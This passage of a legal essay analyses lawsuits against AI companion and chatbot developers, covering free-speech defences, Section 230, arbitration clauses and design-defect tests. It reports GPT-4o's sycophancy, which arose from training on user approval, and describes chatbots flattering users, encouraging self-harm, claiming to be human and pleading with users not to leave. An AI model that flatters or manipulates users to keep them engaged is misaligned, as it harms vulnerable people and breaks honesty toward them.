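People on both sides have described the order as deciding more than it did. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says in its summary of the order that outputs "are not protected speech, as they lack the human intention required for expression". Conway did not find that, and she even agreed with the defendants that Garcia's proposed intent test comes from cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning. The project also describes the founders as subject to the court's jurisdiction, but Conway had only given Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that question. Goldman criticizes Conway for finding "there's no speech here", although he also notes that she limited her ruling to that stage of the case.

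The judge ruled only on certain claims against one app, under Florida law and on facts she assumed to be true. She did not decide that chatbots in general are products, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges.

A defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an early appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" and warned that early decisions about new media can become defaults for decades. No appeal court had ruled by January 2026, when Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on unpublished terms. Because of the settlement, Conway never returned to either question with evidence in front of her.

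Two rulings later in 2026 let chatbot suits continue on other grounds. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Seeborg's April decision concerned the overlap between the federal case against OpenAI and the state case. In July, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google for defamation over its Bard chatbot, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal (2026).

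Starbuck does not need to show that Bard is a product, but his claim does require Bard's output to count as a statement for which Google can be responsible. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the argument that chatbot output is not speech at all. Daniel Lyons's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* (2026) offers a view more compatible with Starbuck's claim, arguing that the First Amendment generally covers such output but still allows claims like defamation.

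Developers continue to contest the treatment of chatbots as products. In a suit by a father over his son's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

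### The free-speech argument at its strongest

Defendants have a better free-speech argument than the analogies that failed to persuade Judge Conway. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases it on the right to receive information and the right to editorial control.

The right to receive information belongs to the listener, so it does not matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not on any right of the foreign senders. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article, applies this reasoning to chatbots and concludes that a court would ask whether the words that reached the user carried meaning, and would not need to ask whether a machine can speak. The divorced man's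 conversations plainly carry meaning for him.

The right to editorial control belongs to the developer. The majority in *Moody* compared a platform's choices about which posts to carry to a newspaper's choices about what to print. Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and builds its guardrails. If so, making a companion warm and agreeable is like choosing the tone of a magazine. Barrett's doubts are a much bigger problem for this right than for the listener's right, because the developer does not choose, or even see, each reply a user gets.

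A federal court in Illinois accepted a related argument in *Angelilli v. Activision*, a suit claiming that the game Roblox had addicted children. As Goldman recounts, the court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying the game was engaging, and wrote that free-speech protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". This reasoning especially threatens claims about diffuse harm. An award for one user's mild dependence could lead a company to make its companion colder for everyone, including adults who enjoy it and are not harmed by it.

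### The replies

Garcia's lawyers replied that a chatbot only predicts text, as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reported. This is their weakest answer because it describes how a chatbot produces words, while the alleged harm depends on what those words meant to Sewell.

A second reply is that the output is speech but was part of a wrong. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. Massachusetts's highest court applied this in 2019 when it upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for her part in her boyfriend's suicide, which included pressuring him by text message and phone. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting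 it. The families who rely on California's similar statute can expect OpenAI to cite that decision.

The exception also does little to help a dependent user, because being affectionate to a lonely adult is not a crime. A plaintiff cannot get around this by calling the affection a tort. If that were enough, any state could remove protection from speech by creating a new tort, and *Sullivan* would mean very little.

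The most promising reply is that the lawsuit is about a product's design, and that a safer design would still let users discuss anything they like. Goldman calls this distinction between design and speech "illusory", since nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app expresses. He adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them. A month later, the Supreme Court undercut that point in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. The decision doesn't apply to every chatbot, but it would have helped Garcia's claims about the sexual conversations.

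Goldman's broader objection has some force, but if courts accepted it in full, nearly any safety rule for software would raise a constitutional question, because almost everything a software company makes involves information. *The Listener's First Amendment* acknowledges this danger, citing the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier's warning that companies can use free-speech law to fight ordinary economic regulation.

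### Words, memory and goodbyes

A court could apply the distinction by asking whether a jury can find a feature defective without deciding that a particular message was too harmful to send.

A persona's words fail this test. Suppose the divorced man's companion tells him that nobody else understands him. Under *Winter* that is an idea, and the free-speech defence is at its strongest. His claim would be stronger if the companion had made a false statement of fact, such as saying that it was human or a licensed therapist. Garcia's deceptive practices claim survived partly because some characters insisted that they were real people. Conway also counted the characters' human mannerisms as design. That is debatable, because a stutter written into a chatbot's lines is as expressive as one in a novel.

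A memory function is much easier to treat as part of a product. Garcia (2025) objected in Senate testimony to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The software stores these details regardless of what the chatbot later says, and a developer could let users switch the storage off without removing any topic from conversation. The company would reply that memory does no harm until the chatbot uses it to compose a message, which is true but mainly an argument about causation.

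The hardest feature to classify is a prompt that discourages the user from leaving. Suppose the companion asks the man to stay longer whenever he types "goodnight". The request is speech, but the rule that triggers it looks like product design. In the 2023 social media ruling, the judge held that the First Amendment barred a claim over the timing and clustering of the platforms' own notifications, because a remedy would have controlled when and how much the companies spoke. But the judge allowed claims over the lack of tools for limiting time on the platforms. The man should therefore base his claim on being unable to turn the requests off, rather than on the requests themselves.

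A newer decision on a California law restricting children's social media feeds might also help him somewhat. The judge found that algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A prompt that software selects only because it is likely to keep the user online resembles such a feed, though its words make it more expressive than a ranking of other people's posts.

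Claims about design suit diffuse harm better than claims about words do. Every user has a different conversation, but millions may have the same memory function and the same prompts, so plaintiffs can share evidence about those features. The drawback comes at the causation stage. If the law protects the words, a plaintiff has to show that the memory or the prompts made him worse off, not just that he liked what the companion said.

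## Getting past Section 230 and other limits on liability

A claim that gets past the First Amendment may still fail under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that overrides conflicting state tort law. Its central sentence provides that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" supplied by "another information content provider". That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The victim of a reader's defamatory letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if the letter is posted on Facebook, the victim can sue only the person who wrote it.

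Congress passed Section 230 in response to two defamation cases, which *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, describes. In 1991 a federal court ruled for the online service CompuServe, partly because the company had hardly any editorial control over the newsletter at issue. In 1995 a New York court held a competitor, Prodigy, liable as a publisher because it had removed some offensive posts. Companies could therefore reduce their risk by not moderating at all, and Congress wanted to change that.

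Many courts now use a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes almost any service that lets many people connect to a server;
2. the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker;
3. someone else provided the information in question.

Relabelling a defamation claim as negligence does not get it past Section 230, because courts look at what the alleged duty would require the company to do. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty would require the company to monitor or remove what its users post.

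### How design claims get round the statute

The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of them sued Snap, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit continue because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted, and the speeding was dangerous whether or not anyone saw the picture.

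Calling a website a defective product does not always get a lawsuit past Section 230. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar sued Meta for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's design rewarded hateful posts and so encouraged violence against them. In April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the same court held that Section 230 barred their claims. Judge Ryan Nelson explained that the harm came from what other people had posted, unlike the harm in *Lemmon*. All three judges added that their court's binding precedents read the statute too broadly. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is a product, so a narrower reading of Section 230 might not have saved the case.

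The social media addiction cases fall between these two. Features such as endless scrolling display other people's posts, but the plaintiffs say the features are harmful whatever the posts contain. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal cases in Oakland, assessed the features individually and held that Section 230 protects many of them.

The Massachusetts high court took a different approach on 10 April 2026. It was the first state high court to consider the question, according to Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2026). The state had sued Meta over four kinds of Instagram feature: frequent notifications, endless scrolling and autoplay, posts that disappear, and rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals. The court held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for the content of what it published. The state's claim was "indifferent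 as to the content", so Section 230 did not apply. The state could also sue over Meta's assurances that Instagram was safe, since those were Meta's own words.

The Massachusetts court acknowledged that this goes further than *Lemmon*. Snapchat's filter was dangerous even if the user published nothing, while Instagram's features are tools for publishing. Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and may have eliminated it there.

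After losing the K.G.M. trial in Los Angeles, Meta argued that the plaintiff's addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

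Meta's argument is stronger when the content of the posts helps explain the injury. If a girl develops an eating disorder after seeing hundreds of posts about dieting, it is hard to explain her injury without mentioning the posts. The subject of the videos matters much less if she loses two hours of sleep a night because they never stop. Section 230 is therefore easier to avoid in a claim about compulsive use than in many claims about more serious injuries, an unusual advantage for plaintiffs with diffuse harms.

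### The dispute over early appeals

Meta and TikTok had asked the Ninth Circuit to review some of Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the court dismissed the appeals as too early and did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design. Parties usually cannot appeal before a final judgment, but there is an exception for immunity from suit, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect a defendant from the trial itself. The judges held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, so the exception did not apply.

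Meta relied on a sentence in Section 230 that forbids both bringing a "cause of action" and imposing liability under inconsistent state law. It argued that the first ban would be redundant unless it gave Meta a right not to face the suit. The Massachusetts court had accepted this reading and therefore heard Meta's appeal before trial, but Meta lost. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress might have included both bans just to be thorough, and it required a much clearer guarantee of that right before it would allow an early appeal.

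The case for early immunity rests mainly on cost. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services can't afford years of litigation even if they would eventually win, so they may delete lawful posts whenever someone threatens to sue, or stop hosting users' speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision. Its *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that companies try hard to avoid the stage where they must hand over internal documents, and reports that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

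EFF's concern is serious for a small forum that hosts strangers' posts, but less persuasive for a company whose own model writes the text, because that company may have no Section 230 defence to protect. The ruling matters a lot to people suing chatbot developers in federal courts in the western states, since much of their evidence of carelessness will be in internal documents. It does not bind California's state courts, where most of the ChatGPT suits are. In those courts, a company that loses on this point can ask an appeal court to step in early, but the appeal court can refuse.

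### Who provides a chatbot's words

ChatGPT and Character.AI both connect many users to a server, so their developers should easily meet the first part of the test. Whether they meet the second part depends on the claim. If the divorced man sues over a memory function that he cannot switch off, he is not trying to hold the developer responsible for any particular message, so Section 230 would not apply under the Massachusetts approach. If he sues over what the companion told him, he is treating the developer as a speaker, and the outcome depends on who provided the words.

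The closest ruling on whether Section 230 covers replies written by an AI model involves advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in a share fraud claimed that Meta's generative AI tool had written parts of the scammers' ads. Judge Seeborg, who is also hearing the federal suit against OpenAI, refused in March 2026 to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers had provided the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the scammers' ads.

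Goldman suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, though it may still cover text that the model copies from a user or another source. That fits the statute, which defines a content provider to include a company that creates information even "in part." Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI is the publisher of its output. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, saying that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written.

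The opposing view is that a model only rearranges information from other people. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT depends on its users' prompts and on training data written by others, much as a search engine depends on queries and websites. Courts have also protected companies whose "neutral tools" are misused, and have held that a company loses its protection only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The point about training data seems weak, because a novelist who learned to write from other people's books is still the author of her own. The point about prompts is stronger, because if a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling of a defamatory letter, nearly everything harmful in the result came from the user.

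OpenAI could try this argument against Allan Brooks, since the mathematical theory he discussed with ChatGPT began with his own questions. But he complains about ChatGPT's repeated assurances that the theory was real, which he did not write. Claims over sycophancy are nearly always about what the model added.

Character.AI lets users create characters, give them a personality and write their opening greeting. The greeting is much like a profile on a dating site. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that such a site was not liable for a false profile posted by a user. A claim that Character Technologies should have deleted an offensive character would therefore face a strong Section 230 defence. The conversation that follows the greeting is different, because the company's model writes each of the character's replies.

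Section 230 allows the same words to have two content providers, so the user's contribution does not automatically protect the company. A court would ask whose contribution made the reply harmful. If the character's creator wrote "never let the user leave", the company can argue that its model followed someone else's instruction. It cannot argue this if the creator wrote only "a kind medieval queen" and the model began begging a child to stay. Plaintiffs should request the character's hidden instructions early in the case, because the chat transcript may not show who was responsible.

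An AI company has its strongest claim to Section 230 protection when its model quotes a web page exactly and links to it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was not liable for a search result that ran together text from two court cases and made a man look like a child abuser. A summary is harder to classify because the model generates new wording and may add a mistake. Lawfare discusses a further complication with Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, because the same service distributes a post and generates an answer about whether it is true.

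Courts also disagree about whether a company's choice of what to show users is its own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that it was, and let a mother sue over a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter. A New York appeal court rejected that approach in 2025, and the Ninth Circuit's precedents also conflict with it. Under *Anderson*, a chatbot company might be liable for choosing to show a harmful page even if its chatbot quoted the page exactly.

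### Whether chatbot companies have used the defence

Developers have so far made little use of Section 230. Bloomberg Government reported that Character Technologies based its first motion to dismiss on the First Amendment. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that often represents companies, says in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) that many early disputes over conversational AI do not depend on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, for example, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its answer as fact.

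OpenAI lists Section 230 among its defences in the Raines' case, alongside lack of causation and misuse, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. Listing a defence only preserves the right to argue it, and OpenAI must still persuade a judge that someone else provided ChatGPT's replies.

Developers may be reluctant to press a Section 230 defence because it partly conflicts with their free-speech defence. A company that claims editorial control over a chatbot's replies is saying that they express its own choices, but Section 230 requires it to show that the information came from someone else. Nelson noted that neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court had settled whether the two laws use the same idea of a company's own speech, and a developer can avoid some of the problem by relying on its users' right to receive information. Still,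 a jury that hears both arguments may wonder who, if anyone, is responsible for the chatbot's replies.

Plaintiffs have a similar problem, because an argument that defeats one defence can strengthen another. The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false ads. Meta responded that theirs was a securities claim, which federal law did not let them bring in that form. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June. A companion user who argues that every reply is the developer's own speech gets past Section 230 but strengthens the developer's First Amendment defence. The divorced man can reduce this risk by suing mainly over the memory function.

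### Bills that would change the rules

Congress could make these claims easier or harder. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal claim covering emotional distress, which could help plaintiffs who cannot meet strict state rules on psychological injury. It would also restrict developers' use of contract terms to avoid liability. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

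An earlier bill, proposed in 2023 by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have removed Section 230's protection from claims involving generative AI. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote, and the bill lapsed. If *Bouck* is right, such a law would mostly confirm what Section 230 already means, though it would save plaintiffs years of argument.

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offers them a safe harbour from liability. To qualify, they would have to publish technical information about their models, and the protection would apply only when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the AI to serve clients. People don't use companions that way, so the bill would not affect the divorced man's claim.

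Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a greater threat. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" ones. Negligence law applies to every business, so a ban on laws aimed at AI would probably not affect it. A statute written for chatbots, such as California's SB 243, is more likely to be preempted. Its rules for minors may be safer than the rest because, under Trump's order, the administration's proposal for Congress should not override state child-safety laws.

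California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

### Arbitration clauses and waivers

A developer may not need Section 230 if the user has agreed to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. Many online services require users to accept such agreements, and the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause that also banned class actions. Clauses like this especially hinder claims for diffuse harm, which are often too small to bring one at a time.

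An adult can argue that the company never gave clear notice of the terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause that a website had mentioned in tiny grey print. A company can also lose its right to arbitrate by litigating for too long. The California Supreme Court held in *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024) that the party opposing arbitration does not have to show that the delay harmed it, so a developer that wants arbitration should ask for it promptly.

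Minors have more ways to escape a companion's terms. California lets people cancel most contracts that they made as children, either before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a woman had signed an arbitration agreement when she started work at a restaurant at 16. An appeal court held that she had cancelled it by suing after she became an adult. But in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois would not let minors keep using Facebook while rejecting its terms on where they could sue. A teenager who wants to cancel a companion's terms would therefore be wise to stop using it first, which may be especially hard for a teenager who depends on it.

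Even then, an arbitrator may get to decide whether the child can cancel. A federal appeals court ruled that way in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a case about a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said the companion maker Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration. The company relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. Since 2022, federal law has let people who allege sexual harassment refuse arbitration, and a child who received sexual messages from a chatbot could try to use that exception. A court would first have to decide whether a company can commit harassment through software.

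Bereaved parents in California are better able to avoid arbitration, because a wrongful death claim belongs to them and they may never have accepted any terms. In *Avila v. Southern California Specialty Care* (2018), an appeal court refused to send a son's wrongful death claim to arbitration under an agreement made on his father's behalf. But the dead person's own agreement may apply to a survival action.

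A waiver or a cap on damages limits what a user can recover even if the case stays in court. OpenAI cited the liability limits in its terms when it responded to the Raines' lawsuit, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Denies Liability in Teen Suicide Lawsuit, Citing Misuse of ChatGPT*. California courts enforce some waivers of ordinary negligence, but the state's supreme court has refused to enforce releases of liability for future gross negligence, and in 2025 it held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A seller also cannot use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for a defective product that injures a consumer. A ruling that a companion is a product would also help the divorced man, because the developer could not use its waiver to defeat his strict liability claim.

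These terms do not bind a government that has not agreed to them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could seek damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. State attorneys general can make the same argument when they sue on behalf of users who accepted the terms.

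## Showing that the design was defective or the warning inadequate

A plaintiff whose claim gets past the legal shields must still show that something was wrong with the companion. The injury alone does not prove this, since even a well-made kitchen knife can cut someone. American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective, and under either test the outcome can depend on the burden of proof.

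### The two tests for a design defect

Both tests appear in the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when his co-workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. Barker argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that steady a machine on uneven ground. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience, and the jury sided with it. The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the design was "unreasonably dangerous" for its intended use, which required Barker to prove too much.

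Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the company intended or could reasonably foresee. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), includes foreseeable misuse, so OpenAI would gain little by arguing that it never meant ChatGPT to be anyone's friend. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* explains that jurors can draw on their own experience in applying this test.

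The Raines argue in their *First Amended Complaint* that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage self-harm. This argument is persuasive about a crisis but much less so about mild dependence, because people already expect entertaining apps to be hard to put down, and few have any settled idea of how safe a simulated friend should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted the test.

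The other test weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. Lawyers call it risk-benefit in California and risk-utility elsewhere. Under *Barker*, jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost with that design. In California the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. Because the company has most of the technical evidence, it must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Jurors may judge the design in hindsight, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

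Many other states put the whole burden on the plaintiff. Under the Restatement (Third), as quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, the two law professors who drafted the rule, defend it as the majority position. One of its exceptions covers products so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them, such as an exploding cigar, but a companion that comforts many of its users would not qualify.

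A negligent design claim involves a similar balance but depends on what the company knew or should have known. The jury compares the likelihood and severity of the harm with the burden of preventing it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003).

The requirement to show an alternative design can help plaintiffs who benefited from their companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares a user's situation with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. The Restatement uses the second comparison. Even if the divorced man is less lonely than he would be without an app, he can argue that a better app would have comforted him without taking five hours a night.

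### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Most complaints against OpenAI blame sycophancy, which a developer can produce by accident if it trains a model on users' approval. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If users' ratings count towards the score and users prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users.

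OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a GPT-4o update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

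Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought that the model "felt" slightly off. But the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". Staff noticed the problem that weekend, edited the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

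The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to flatter users so that they would trust it and keep talking. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says the aim was "to keep the user hooked and engaged". OpenAI has admitted rewarding users' approval, which is different from rewarding time spent, because someone can like a reply and then close the app. It also says it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests new models, so plaintiffs will want to know how much those patterns influenced its decisions.

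The April update itself can have harmed only people who used it in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it, which limits what the episode can prove. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about the April update, and Adam had died on 11 April, two weeks before its release. Paul Hebert's lockdown came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

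OpenAI's replacement of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o is useful mainly as evidence of what the company knew and could do. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it replaced the bad version within days. But many plaintiffs were using earlier or later versions, so they need to propose something safer than those. They could propose giving users' ratings less weight, or testing for sycophancy before every launch, as OpenAI later promised to do. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs use a company's later improvements as evidence in strict liability claims. Plaintiffs in California cannot use such improvements to prove negligence, and federal courts generally exclude them for both purposes.

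Using less feedback discards useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Some people will also miss the flattery. Knox and colleagues distinguish what people want now from what they want to want, using the example of giving a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. On that view, a jury should give little weight to a user's enjoyment of constant agreement if he would rather not depend on it. But encouragement may still help a discouraged person, and no one has a reliable way to train a model to give each user only as much as he needs.

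### Other features that plaintiffs blame

Human-like emotional language is the hardest feature to remove without loss. The Raines object to phrases like "I can see how much pain you're in", which they say blur the line between an automatic response and real care, especially for teenagers. A developer could use a plainer style and stop its chatbot from claiming feelings, and ChatGPT would still be good at helping with homework. But a companion app that expressed no affection would be a different product, just as a convertible with a steel roof is no longer a convertible. It is therefore hard to call a companion app defective for being affectionate.

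Persistent memory is easier to change. The Raines allege that OpenAI switched memory on by default and that GPT-4o used the stored information to keep Adam engaged. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could leave memory off until users ask for it, or exclude intimate disclosures. Users would then have to repeat themselves, which could be painful for someone who has already explained a bereavement.

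The Raines also complain that OpenAI ignored months of signs that their son was in danger. A chatbot without memory cannot detect a gradual decline, so this complaint is hard to reconcile with their objection to memory. Their case would be stronger if they argued that OpenAI should have used the stored information to detect danger, not to deepen their son's attachment to the chatbot.

Replies that discourage leaving have the weakest justification. Knox and colleagues cite reports of users who felt guilty about abandoning their companions, and of companions that said they were hurt by being left or afraid of it. The obvious alternative is a companion that accepts a goodbye. Knox and colleagues also suggest giving relationships a happy ending, and mention Tamagotchis, 1990s virtual pets, some of which grew up, found a partner and moved away. Few users would lose much if their companion stopped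 pleading with them. Follow-up questions are a closer case, because a question that keeps Rita Chesterton online at night may help a student stuck on an essay. A switch that reliably turned off follow-up questions would serve both users.

The Raines propose verified parental consent to fix weak age checks. They say OpenAI's parental controls are optional and that a reporter bypassed them within minutes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general who sued in October 2026 object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. Verification would require adults to give up some privacy, and some teenagers would lose access to help they cannot ask their parents for. California's SB 1119 will make it harder for developers to argue that age checks are infeasible.

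The parties dispute whether ChatGPT should end a conversation when a user is in crisis. According to the Raines, OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse content that encouraged self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines want a firm stop, and note that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. Those refusals show that a stop was feasible, but not that it would be safer. A person who has told nobody else about their distress might experience a refusal as another rejection, while people writing about grief or researching a novel would lose a useful tool. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's later restrictions made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

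Unlimited sessions make these problems worse. The Raines say that Adam eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with GPT-4o. They cite OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on one measure of self-harm safety when questions were asked one at a time, but 73.5 percent in longer dialogues. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some safeguards might not work in long conversations and said it was trying to fix this. A developer could cap daily use or, more gently, prompt users to take a break. A strict cap might cut someone off at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake.

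### A worked example: a prompt to take a break

Suppose an app has a million adult users and no break prompt. A plaintiff says it should have shown one after two hours of continuous chat. All the figures below are invented.

| Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 10 million |
| Prompts that interrupt a harmless session | 9 million |
| Annoyance from those interruptions, at 10 cents each | $900,000 |
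| Enjoyable sessions abandoned (1 in 20 of those interrupted), at $2 each | $900,000 |
| Building and maintaining the feature | $200,000 |
| **Total cost of the prompt** | **$2 million** |
| Users harmed by long sessions without the prompt | 20,000 |
| **Total harm, at $1,000 each** | **$20 million** |

Leaving out the prompt looks like a defect if the prompt would spare more than 10 percent of the 20,000 users, because the harm avoided would then exceed the prompt's $2 million cost. Sparing 20 percent would avoid $4 million of harm, while sparing 5 percent would avoid only $1 million, in which case the company was right to leave the prompt out.

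The plaintiff can improve his case by proposing a better prompt. If the app could halve the number of wrong interruptions without missing anyone at risk, the cost would fall to $1.1 million, and sparing 5.5 percent of the harmed users would be enough to justify it. Even a prompt that did nothing for dependence would be worth its cost if it prevented one death every five years, because US regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

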